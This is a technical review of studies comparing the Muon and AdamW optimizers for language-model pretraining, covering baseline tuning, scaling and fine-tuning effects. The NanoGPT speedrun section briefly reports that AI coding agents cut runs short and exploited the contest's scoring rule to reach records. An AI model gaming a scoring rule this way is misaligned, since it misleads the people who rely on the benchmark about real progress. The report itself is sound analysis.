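Wen and colleagues then solved for the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss. If, hypothetically, Muon used 20 billion tokens and AdamW would need 28 billion, the speedup is 1.4. This is a ratio of data at a fixed model size, while Moonshot AI's speedup is a ratio of compute, with model size growing along with data. Near the compute-optimal point, small speedups are about the same on both measures, because an extra 1% of data helps as much as an extra 1% of compute. In much longer runs, extra data helps less, so the same gap in loss gives a larger ratio of data. The difference in method therefore does not explain why Wen and colleagues found smaller speedups than Moonshot AI.

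The study found that inflated claims came mainly from the baseline's learning rate. Several earlier teams had taken their AdamW baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast as the baseline in those papers.

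Different optimizers can need different settings, so giving both methods the same ones does not ensure a fair comparison. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of its momentum, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small tuning errors can also reverse a ranking. In one experiment on a model with 520 million parameters, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces the noise in the gradient.

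A baseline can be weak even after tuning. The developers of the Sophia optimizer searched for AdamW's best learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which makes the best rate much lower. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW for models below 500 million parameters.

Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off. They list Moonshot AI's paper among those that compared optimizers at intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

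No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. Muon, SOAP and the other optimizers that use the matrix structure were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. SOAP's developers, who had tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a 1.4-times speedup, one of the claims closest to the new measurements.

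A developer could have gotten about the same 1.1-times speedup by making a small change to AdamW instead of switching to Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov's version of momentum. The Muon model also did not score higher on standard tests, averaging 66.98 on ten benchmarks after 193 billion tokens, compared with 67.15 for the AdamW model.

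The strongest reason to doubt Moonshot AI's baseline is that its learning rate looks low. For models with 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. Moonshot AI used 0.00091 for its model with 545 million, between a ninth and a quarter of those values. This does not prove that its grid search failed, because the best learning rate also depends on the network's width and depth, the batch size and the data. Moonshot AI's model was much wider and less than half as deep. Rerunning Moonshot AI's setup would have settled the question, but Wen and colleagues did not do this.

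### A second benchmark with different winners

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a similarly ambitious test, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU hours. The dense models had 124 million to 720 million parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model had 520 million.

AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, was the best optimizer in most of Semenov and colleagues' tests. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and Mars clearly beat all the others, including Muon. Of the two versions of Muon tested, Moonshot AI's, which applies weight decay to all parameters, did far better than Jordan's original at every size of dense model. A paper that doesn't specify which version of Muon it used may therefore be reporting results for a much weaker method than the one behind the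 52% figure.

Run length also mattered. With 124 million parameters and small batches, Moonshot AI's version of Muon performed best on 1 billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix overtook it and AdamW closed the gap. Semenov and colleagues tuned on 2.1 billion tokens and kept those settings for other run lengths, except 16.8 billion, for which they retuned. At that length, AdamW worked better with β₂ = 0.999 than with 0.95, the value most language model developers use. A baseline with the usual settings can therefore be too weak, particularly in long runs.

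Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse, even though both teams had tuned carefully. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors optimizers like Mars and AdEMAMix that average out the noise. This advantage shrinks with larger batches.

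At 720 million parameters, the batch sizes were similar, so tuning has to explain the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues searched more widely and found that higher rates worked better. They also tuned Muon's matrices and embeddings separately, which improved its results. This account comes from Wen and colleagues, who are one side of the disagreement and call their investigation initial.

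Later work supports the claim about batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) held the model, data and number of tokens fixed, retuned five optimizers at every batch size, and found that none was best at all of them. Khona and colleagues trained models with several billion parameters on batches of up to 100 million tokens and found that AdamW's results deteriorated while those of Muon and SOAP held up. A developer who uses many chips needs large batches, so the conditions that favor Muon are common in large training runs. But comparing two optimizers at the same large batch size measures something different from comparing them each at its own best batch size.

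### Equal data, equal time and equal tuning

Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW under all three kinds of budget. They used the two small language models and two versions of the image task described earlier, all on a single A100 chip. For each task they tried 23 settings of each optimizer, chose the best and ran it with five seeds, which gave 20 pairs of runs across the four tasks. They fixed every choice before looking at the test data.

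With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. On the language models, its loss was 4.8% and 7.0% lower. Chance is very unlikely to explain results this consistent across seeds, at least for these four tasks.

With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. AdamW's final loss was 3.6% lower on the smaller language model and 0.7% lower on the larger, though the larger model's uncertainty interval just included zero. Muon spent 56% to 63% of its training time on the optimizer step, compared with about 9% for AdamW. In the time AdamW took to finish its run, Muon got through 38% of the data on the smaller model and 47% on the larger. To break even, Muon would have needed to be about 2.7 times as data-efficient as AdamW on the smaller model and 2.1 times on the larger.

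This test disadvantages Muon in two ways that are easy to miss. Muon's learning-rate schedule was set for the full amount of data, so when AdamW finished, Muon was less than halfway through and its learning rate was still high. A Muon run planned to end at that point would have had a lower loss, and AdamW's 0.7% lead could well have disappeared. Each update also covered only 4,096 tokens. Orthogonalization takes the same time per update regardless of the number of tokens, so it takes a far smaller share of training time with batches of millions of tokens. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their time results to large models.

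In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle used a better method to equalize training time. He trained AdamW for 50,000 steps and planned Muon's schedule for 43,000, which took the same time, so both runs ended with their learning rates fully reduced. The model had 4.7 billion parameters, and each batch contained about 2.1 million tokens. Lingle tried five learning rates for each optimizer. Muon reached a loss of 2.237, and AdamW reached 2.243.

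This difference is small, but Muon achieved it with 14% less data, so its speedup in data must be more than 50/43, or 1.16, if the learning rates were good enough. Lingle tested learning rates a factor of two apart, which is coarse given how sensitive Wen and colleagues found the ranking to be.

In an earlier test with 1.2 billion parameters and about 26 billion tokens, Lingle ran AdamW and Muon for the same number of steps. AdamW reached a loss of 2.516 and Muon 2.514, a gap that another random seed might reverse. Moonshot AI's curves imply a gap of about 0.09 for its model with 1.1 billion parameters and 28.5 billion tokens. The two experiments differ in data and settings, but those differences seem unlikely to almost eliminate a robust twofold speedup.

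Equal tuning is the third kind of budget. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how much worse a developer would do by trying only some of the 23 settings, chosen at random, than by using the best one. They compared the average loss over the whole run. With one trial, the expected penalty was 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With five trials, it fell to 0.4% and 1.7%. In these experiments, Muon was the riskier choice for a developer who could not tune.

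The penalty depends on which settings the researchers put in the pool, so it is not a fixed property of Muon. Four hyperparameters change with scale for AdamW and only one for Muon, which suggests that Muon may be easier to carry from a small model to a large one.

### A gain that mostly disappeared

Muon can also be the poorly tuned baseline. Muon-SW, a proposed variant, weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls, while ordinary Muon keeps the decay coefficient constant. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared the two on mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, using bits per byte, which is the loss converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes.

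When both methods used the same settings, the variant led by 0.035 bits per byte on the smallest model, a 1.52x speedup. Xin then tuned both methods, searching over the learning rate and its product with the weight decay. This cut the lead by more than 90%, to 0.0026 bits per byte, a 1.03x speedup.

This happened because the shared setting was bad for both methods but worse for the baseline, ordinary Muon. The best product of learning rate and weight decay was 0.26 times the shared value for the variant and 0.19 times for ordinary Muon. The variant weakened the decay, which partly corrected a setting that was too strong, while tuning corrected that setting directly.

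The remaining gain seems to be real, since the variant won with all four seeds and the 95% interval, 0.0018 to 0.0034, excludes zero. The share of the original gap that remained after tuning also grew with model size, from about 10% on the smallest model to 21% on the largest, using a simpler search that was the same for all sizes. The evidence for this trend is weaker, because Xin ran the larger models with one seed each and some of the best settings lay outside the range the search covered.

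Xin also tested the common shortcut of tuning small models and extrapolating the settings to a larger one. Compared with tuning the larger model directly, the extrapolated settings raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant. These errors are 27% and 39% of the variant's lead after tuning, which was only 0.0051 at that size. Researchers can therefore rely less on settings from another scale when the claimed speedup is small.

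### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first set a record, deals with weak baselines by letting anyone improve them. Contestants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, and they publish their code and logs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. These records cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

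Only part of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun is due to optimizers. Many of the improvements described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* involve the model's architecture, low-precision arithmetic or the software that runs attention. Muon's share can't be determined from the records, because each record builds on all the earlier ones.

A separate optimizer track solves this problem. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), contestants must keep the same 124-million-parameter model and the same data. They may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the schedule and the initial weights. The score is the number of steps taken to reach the target loss, with no limit on time. A record must also pass a statistical test, so that nobody can win by trying many seeds and submitting the luckiest.

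The contest's *Leaderboard* gives starting baselines from April 2026 of 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,600 for Muon, a speedup of 1.56. In their Hyperball paper, Wen and colleagues list later results:

| Optimizer | Steps to the target loss | AdamW's steps divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 1.00 |
| AdamW with Hyperball | 4,875 | 1.15 |
| Muon, first baseline | 3,600 | 1.56 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 1.69 |
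| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | 1.69 |
| NorMuon | 3,250 | 1.73 |
| A SOAP variant with Hyperball | 3,125 | 1.80 |

Tuning alone cut Muon's step count from 3,600 to 3,325. The AdamW figure comes from a single run from the day the baselines were posted. Most contestants start from Muon, so they have a reason to improve it, but they have little reason to improve AdamW because it is too far behind to win. The ratios in the last column are therefore probably too high. Tuned Muon's advantage drops from 1.69 to 1.47 when the baseline is AdamW with Hyperball.

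By May 2026 the record was 2,930 steps, set after Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, let two AI coding agents work on the track for about two weeks, with some 10,000 runs. The best human result was 2,990. Dividing 5,625 by 2,930 gives 1.92, which matches the running example only by coincidence. The record run combines Muon with parts of SOAP and many other changes, and nobody has used 10,000 runs to tune AdamW.

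The agents made some of the mistakes that human researchers make. They did not always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer, so they dropped ideas that might have worked. Poor tuning can hide real gains as well as create false ones. One of the agents also stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. The best runs exploited the scoring rule in a similar way, reaching the target at about step 2,920 of a 3,050-step schedule.

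A contest like this gives good evidence that a method works when other people use it, and the public logs make cheating or a broken baseline easy to spot. But thousands of runs on one model also tune the settings to that model, its data and its target loss, so a lead of 25 steps may not carry over to other setups. The step count also leaves out the extra time that a complicated optimizer takes for each step.

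### Signs of an unfair test

A reader can find many of these problems without rerunning any experiments. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it appears to confirm Moonshot AI's result. It reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute on models with 30 million to 200 million parameters, but it describes the AdamW baseline only as a standard implementation with weight decay.

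Their experiment with a 54-million-parameter model raises a further doubt. AdamW took 33,000 steps to reach the target, Muon took 17,000, and Muon without orthogonalization, which leaves only momentum, took 22,000. Gradient descent with momentum normally does worse than AdamW on language models, so its large lead here suggests that the AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Elsewhere, Mehta and colleagues report that Muon saves 10% to 15% of the tokens. For the same model and target loss, compute is proportional to tokens, so this figure and the 48% to 52% figure for compute cannot both be right.

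The most common signs are these:

| Problem | How it appears in a paper |
|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | AdamW's settings come from an older recipe, or the paper calls them "standard" and describes no search |
| Shared settings | One table of hyperparameters serves both methods |
| Search range too narrow | The best learning rate is the highest or lowest value tried |
| Unfinished runs | The speedup comes from the middle of two loss curves, before the learning rate has fallen |
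| Only one regime | All runs use the same batch size or the same number of tokens per parameter |
| Noise | The gap is in the third decimal place and there is one run per method |
| Mixed units | The abstract promises less training time, but the experiments count steps or tokens |
| Unclear conversion | A small gap in loss becomes a large speedup, and the paper gives no exponent or floor |
| Implausible side results | A version without the key idea still beats the baseline easily |

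These signs cast doubt on the size of a method's gain, but none of them proves that the method doesn't work. Moonshot AI's comparison shows several of them, because it used shared settings and only one ratio of tokens to parameters, but Muon has still beaten AdamW at equal data in most careful tests since then.

### The running example after tuning

At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.1 times for Muon over tuned AdamW. Their later paper found about the same speedup in a second setup with a slightly different architecture. With Hyperball in place of weight decay, Muon's speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 times, and it grew with longer training. Hyperball's inventors made this measurement, so it needs independent confirmation more than the figure for plain Muon does.

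Moonshot AI's models were of similar size, so size cannot explain its 1.92-fold speedup. The most likely reason is how the baseline was tuned, though differences in batch size, data and architecture could also explain it. Lingle's speedup of more than 1.16-fold at 4.7 billion parameters also fits a modest gain better than a twofold one.

For models of about a billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW therefore falls from 1.92 times to between 1.1 and 1.3 times. Muon needs roughly 77% to 91% of the data that AdamW needs, instead of 52% of the compute. Frontier training compute grows 5 times a year, so it increases by a factor of 1.1 in about three weeks, 1.3 in two months, and 1.92 in almost five months.

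## Checking whether the speedup holds for larger models

The speedups of 1.1 to 1.3 come from models of about a billion parameters. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly three million times as much. Nobody trains a model of Grok 4's size twice just to compare optimizers, so researchers have to infer the speedup at that size from much smaller runs.

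### Why a speedup can change with size

Some problems become serious only in larger models. When Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 621-million-parameter model with the standard version of SOAP, the loss jumped early on but then recovered. In a dense 8-billion-parameter model, the same fault made training diverge. Muon may have a milder weakness of this sort. The gradients of larger matrices tend to have more very small singular values, many of them smaller than the rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic that Newton–Schulz uses. Muon then amplifies these errors along with real patterns.

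Other gains fade as training gets longer. Jordan and colleagues found that Muon works better when it orthogonalizes the query, key and value matrices separately. Khona and colleagues found that, in a model with 30 billion parameters, this lowered the loss early in training but made no difference by the end of a trillion tokens.

Muon handles large batches better than AdamW, so if batch size grows with model size, the measured speedup can grow even if model size itself has no effect.

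Poor tuning can also create or reverse a trend. When Xin compared two weight-decay rules for Muon using the same settings for both, the new rule's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew eightfold. After Xin tuned both rules, the lead appeared to grow instead, from 0.0036 to 0.0051.

### Testing for a trend

A test needs at least three or four model sizes, because two points can't show whether a trend is levelling off. It also needs several ratios of tokens to parameters, since developers often train far beyond the compute-optimal amount to get a small model that is cheap to run. The researchers should state their rule for changing each hyperparameter with model size. They can check the rule at the largest size by doubling and halving each setting to see whether the loss improves.

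The simplest description of a trend is a power law:

f(C) = f₀ · (C / C₀)^δ

Here f₀ is the speedup at a reference amount of compute C₀. The speedup is constant if δ is zero, grows with compute if δ is positive, and shrinks with compute if δ is negative.

Small errors become large ones when researchers extend such a line. Suppose they measure a speedup of 1.25 at both 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, with a standard error of 4% each time. These figures are assumed. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute differs 85-fold between the two sizes. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the larger model to Grok 4 is 3.35 times as long as the step between the two models. Extending the line that far multiplies the error by

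√(4.35² + 3.35²) ≈ 5.5

The predicted speedup for Grok 4 is still 1.25, but its standard error is now 22%. One standard error in either direction gives a range from 1.0 (no speedup) to almost 1.6.

### A speedup that shrank

In the first benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon's speedup over tuned AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 times at 300 million and 520 million, and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

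By contrast, the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers grew with more data, for models of up to 520 million parameters trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens. But at 16 times the compute-optimal number, SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, beat Muon on the models with 130 million and 300 million parameters. Even NAdamW, a simple variant of AdamW, beat Muon on the smaller model. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP's running record of gradient sizes, which Muon lacks, becomes more useful in long runs.

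They then fitted scaling laws to the losses of AdamW and Muon. The fit predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the compute-optimal amount of data. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the speedup falls from 1.4 to 1.1 while compute grows 85-fold, δ is about −0.054, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the speedup by 12%. On this trend, Muon loses its advantage at about 3 billion parameters.

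The predicted run at 7 billion parameters would need 34 times the compute of the compute-optimal run at 1.2 billion, so the warning about extrapolation applies to that prediction. The last measured point, at 1.2 billion parameters, is also uncertain because Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon. If the predicted learning rate was worse for Muon than for AdamW, the measured speedup of 1.1 is too low.

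### The case for better rescaling

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that this kind of error explains most of the disagreement about Muon. Their remedy starts from maximal update parameterization (μP), an existing method that sets the learning rate so that a single update changes each layer's output by about the same amount regardless of the model's width, which is how many numbers one layer passes to the next.

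The rule differs between the two optimizers. Consider a layer with n inputs and n outputs, where each input has a typical size of 1:

- AdamW's first update changes every weight by the learning rate η. The effects of the n inputs largely add up, so each output changes by about η · n. To keep this constant, η has to fall in proportion to 1/n.
- Muon's update, before any scaling factor, has a largest singular value of about 1. It can therefore change the output by no more than about η times the size of the input, whatever the width. The best η stays the same.

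For a matrix that isn't square, Muon's learning rate should be proportional to √(outputs / inputs).

Moonshot AI's version of Muon multiplies the update to an n × n matrix by 0.2 · √n, so its learning rate should fall as 1/√n as the model gets wider. AdamW's should fall faster, as 1/n. A developer who uses AdamW's rule for both optimizers makes Muon's updates too weak in wide models. If the width quadruples, each update's effect on the output halves. Qiu and colleagues therefore call it incorrect to scale Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of AdamW's updates, though doing so is convenient and common.

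Weight decay also has to be adjusted for model width. At each step it removes a fraction η · λ of every weight, and Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall roughly as 1/n for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, developers get this scaling by accident when they keep λ constant, because η already falls as 1/n. Muon's η does not fall, so a constant λ makes weight decay too strong as the model gets wider.

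To test these rules, Qiu and colleagues trained four models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, rescaled the settings for the others, and trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. Doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay for the larger models did not improve the results of any optimizer.

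Keeping Muon's learning rate and weight decay constant instead made the speedup shrink quickly with model size. When both were reduced in proportion to 1/n, which works for AdamW, the speedup fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion.

The experiment shows that bad rescaling can produce a decline of this size, but not that it did so in the earlier benchmark. Wen and colleagues searched for Muon's best learning rate separately at each size up to 520 million parameters, so a bad rescaling rule could not have misled them at those sizes. The two teams also used different data and batch sizes. Qiu and colleagues used only about 130,000 tokens per batch, which they expect to understate Muon's advantage.

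Qiu and colleagues also tested a narrow range of sizes. Their largest model is only three times as wide as their smallest, and they measured the speedup at only one ratio of tokens to parameters. They caution that other researchers, using AdamW's predecessor Adam, found that μP can set the learning rate considerably too high over a wider range. NVIDIA's dense model with 8 billion parameters is eight times as wide as the model on which Qiu and colleagues tuned their settings.

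### Hyperball at 1.2 and 8 billion parameters

Hyperball removes part of the rescaling problem because it fixes the size of each weight matrix, so there is no weight decay to set. Wen and colleagues tested whether this made the best learning rate more stable by training narrow models with 4 to 512 layers on 10 billion tokens each. Across these depths, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 4 for Muon with weight decay and 3 for AdamW, but by only 1.4 for either optimizer with Hyperball. With Hyperball, it also changed by about 1.4 when they varied the width 16-fold.

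At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gave a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times, which grew as the training data increased from one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens. Hyperball started slightly behind weight decay in these runs and overtook it only as the learning rate fell, so comparing the two halfway through would have made weight decay look better.

The advantage also lasted in a very long run. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, nearly 1,000 per parameter. Muon with Hyperball had a lower loss than ordinary Muon at every training length. Their fitted loss curves level off at 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 without it, which suggests more data alone would not close the gap.

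The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 159 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. If we assume that AdamW's loss was 2.5 and that the exponent of 0.054 from Moonshot AI's much smaller models still applied, the speedup would be about 1.35. This conversion is very rough, and the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The result is still evidence against the prediction that matrix-based optimizers lose their advantage by 7 billion parameters, but only for Muon with Hyperball, not for the ordinary Muon that the prediction was about.

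### NVIDIA's runs on trillions of tokens

Khona and colleagues ran the largest published comparison covered here. They used a dense model with 8 billion parameters, which mainly served to study SOAP, and three mixture-of-experts models:

- Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. They trained it on 3 trillion tokens.
- A larger Nemotron model has 72 billion parameters and uses 8 billion. They trained it on 1 trillion tokens.
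- Qwen3-30B-A3B, the design of a public Chinese model, also has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion. It served mainly to compare Muon with SOAP.

In the two Nemotron models, Mamba layers replace some of the attention layers. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other, as attention layers do.

Each of the main Nemotron runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 300 times as much as a compute-optimal run at 1.2 billion parameters. The runs used about 1,000 and 125 tokens per active parameter, so they also tested much longer training than most other comparisons.

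The standard batch had 25 million tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only some of the experts, which are blocks of parameters, so each expert processes a small part of the batch. Nemotron-3-Nano sends each token to 6 of 128 experts, so each expert processes about 1.2 million tokens per batch if the router spreads them evenly. Large batches are therefore mainly a problem for the parts of the model that process every token.

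The team reused AdamW's learning rates for Muon by matching the size of the two optimizers' updates, the method that Qiu and colleagues criticize. Weight decay was 0.1 for every optimizer. When they enlarged the batch, they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch raised the rate by a factor of 1.41. Their larger-batch Nemotron runs started with batches of 2 million tokens and increased them in stages.

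At the standard batch size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on Nemotron-3-Nano, with fewer sudden jumps in loss. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens still reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. AdamW got worse when the team doubled its batch size on Nemotron-3-Nano, even with the same gradual increase. At 100 million tokens per batch, the team compared Muon with SOAP, and an improved version of SOAP had a slight lead for most of training.

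The benchmark scores are less clear-cut. The columns give the optimizer and the millions of tokens per batch, and the scores are percentages:

| Test | 30B, AdamW, 25 | 30B, Muon, 25 | 30B, Muon, 50 | 30B, Muon, 75 | 72B, AdamW, 25 | 72B, Muon, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.80 | 74.00 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 54.45 | 58.19 | 56.77 | 55.61 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
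| Coding, average | 62.22 | 62.23 | 63.70 | 61.89 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.65 | 82.52 | 81.57 | 81.47 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common sense, average | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.28 | 82.61 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

With equal batch sizes, Muon was ahead in all five rows on the 30-billion-parameter model, although its lead in coding was only 0.01 points. Khona and colleagues write that Muon keeps improving as the batch grows, but in four of the five rows it scored lower with batches of 75 million tokens than with batches of 50 million.

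On the larger model, AdamW was clearly better at mathematics. It scored 80.2 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 75.6 for Muon, and 87.9 on GSM8K, a set of school problems, against 86.0. The two runs also used different batch sizes, so the optimizer may not be the cause. Another of the team's experiments suggests that chance affects these scores a lot. When they repeated the Muon run with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the mathematics average rose from 80.79 to 83.15, although lower precision should not improve it. A gap of two or three points on these tests is weak evidence about optimizers, and the same caution applies to Muon's lead in mathematics on the smaller model.

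Khona and colleagues did not tune ε, the small constant in each optimizer. They also left open whether other values of β₁, β₂ and ε would help AdamW with large batches, so part of its deterioration could be a tuning problem. The study reports differences in loss but no speedup factor, so it supports Muon's advantage at this scale but doesn't show how large it is.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. If the speedup kept falling by 12% with every tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 0.8 at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and Muon would do clearly worse than AdamW. The very large batches may explain some of the difference, since AdamW is weakest with them.

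### The pretraining evidence side by side

The token ratios for the NVIDIA study count active parameters only. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Study | Model sizes | Tokens per parameter | How settings changed with size | Largest run, FLOP | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, first benchmark | 130M to 1.2B | 20 to 320 | Tuned up to 520M, then predicted | 1.4 × 10^21 | Speedup falls from 1.4 to 1.1 |
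| Qiu and colleagues | 190M to 1.4B | 20 | Tuned at 190M, then rescaled by μP and 1/width | 2.4 × 10^20 | Speedup stays near 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, Hyperball | 1.2B | 20 to 160 | Baseline setup from the first benchmark | 1.4 × 10^21 | Speedup of 1.1, or 1.2 to 1.3 with Hyperball |
| Lingle | 4.7B | 22 | Five learning rates per optimizer | 3 × 10^21 | Speedup in data above 1.16 |
| Wen and colleagues, Hyperball | 8B | 20 | Chosen by hand | 8 × 10^21 | Loss lower by 0.04 with Hyperball |
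| Khona and colleagues | 30B and 72B (3B and 8B active) | 1,000 and 125 | AdamW's learning rates reused | 5 × 10^22 | Lower loss, no speedup factor |

Every study in the table that went beyond 1.4 billion parameters found Muon ahead of AdamW in some form, so the decline in the first benchmark is probably partly due to its settings at 1.2 billion. But the claim of a constant 1.4x speedup is based on only four models, covering a roughly 50-fold range of compute, and none of the larger studies measured how the speedup changes with scale.

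The largest of these runs used about one ten-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold each year, so the gap is probably even larger for the newest models.

### Muon's advantage after fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if the advantage lasts through the later stages of training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that it may not. The Carnegie Mellon team pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on four datasets: two of mathematics, one of general instructions and one of music. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

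After each fine-tuning run, the team measured the model's loss on the new task to see how much it had learned, and its loss on ordinary pretraining text to see how much it had forgotten. A higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so they tried many rates and compared the best combinations of the two that each pretrained model could reach.

Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the Muon models were still better if pretraining had been short, but worse than the AdamW models if it had been long. For StackMathQA, one of the mathematics datasets, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model but at only 10 in the largest. The two crossover points are fairly close in total tokens, at about 10 billion and 6 billion. Companies train their models on trillions of tokens, so if the pattern continued, every production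 model would be far past the crossover.

The reversal occurred even when the pretraining settings were chosen for the best result after fine-tuning rather than the lowest pretraining loss. Li and colleagues think it comes earlier in larger models because, as models grow, Muon's lead in pretraining loss narrows and Muon models forget increasingly more than AdamW models during fine-tuning.

They explain the reversal by how robust the predictions are. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives each possible token a score, its logit. The margin-to-spread ratio for one prediction is

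(correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

If the correct logit is 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 4. Fine-tuning changes all the logits, and when the ratio is high, they can change more before a wrong token's logit exceeds the correct one's.

The Carnegie Mellon team analyzed a single matrix that stores links between pairs of items, such as countries and capitals. After one update, plain gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon if the matrix has to store enough links. For large γ, the number of links per dimension of the matrix, gradient descent's ratio divided by Muon's is approximately

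(3π / 8) · (1 − 0.9 / γ)

This rises towards 1.18 as γ grows. The proof doesn't cover AdamW or a full training run, but the team measured the same pattern in their language models. Muon had the higher ratio with little pretraining data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot.

The number of runs makes the reversal convincing for small models with this kind of fine-tuning. Companies' training differs from these experiments in several ways that could explain why they still use Muon. Companies fine-tune on many tasks at once and can mix in ordinary text to limit forgetting. Li and colleagues do not expect a reversal when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data, and they did not test reinforcement learning, which makes up much of current post-training.

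In Moonshot AI's fine-tuning experiment on a much larger model, Muon did better on GSM8K when pretraining and fine-tuning used the same optimizer. That score measures learning but not forgetting, so it does not refute the new result. A direct test would put two large models that differ only in their optimizer through the same post-training, then measure what each has learned and forgotten. NVIDIA's pair of 30-billion-parameter models, trained with equal batch sizes, would be suitable.

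### Which released models used Muon

The clearest case is Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI trained using Muon with QK-Clip, according to the company's technical report. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60 times the compute used in NVIDIA's largest comparison and about 1/170 of the estimate for Grok 4.

The information about several other models is second-hand. In a post for developers, NVIDIA lists GLM-5 alongside Kimi K2 as a leading open model whose developers used Muon. Li and colleagues count the earlier GLM-4.5 among the models that used Muon or a variant of it, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* names DeepSeek-V4 as another. According to Xin, Microsoft used Muon for most weight matrices in the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 and AdamW for the remaining weights. Many other companies with closed models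 publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which optimizer they use.

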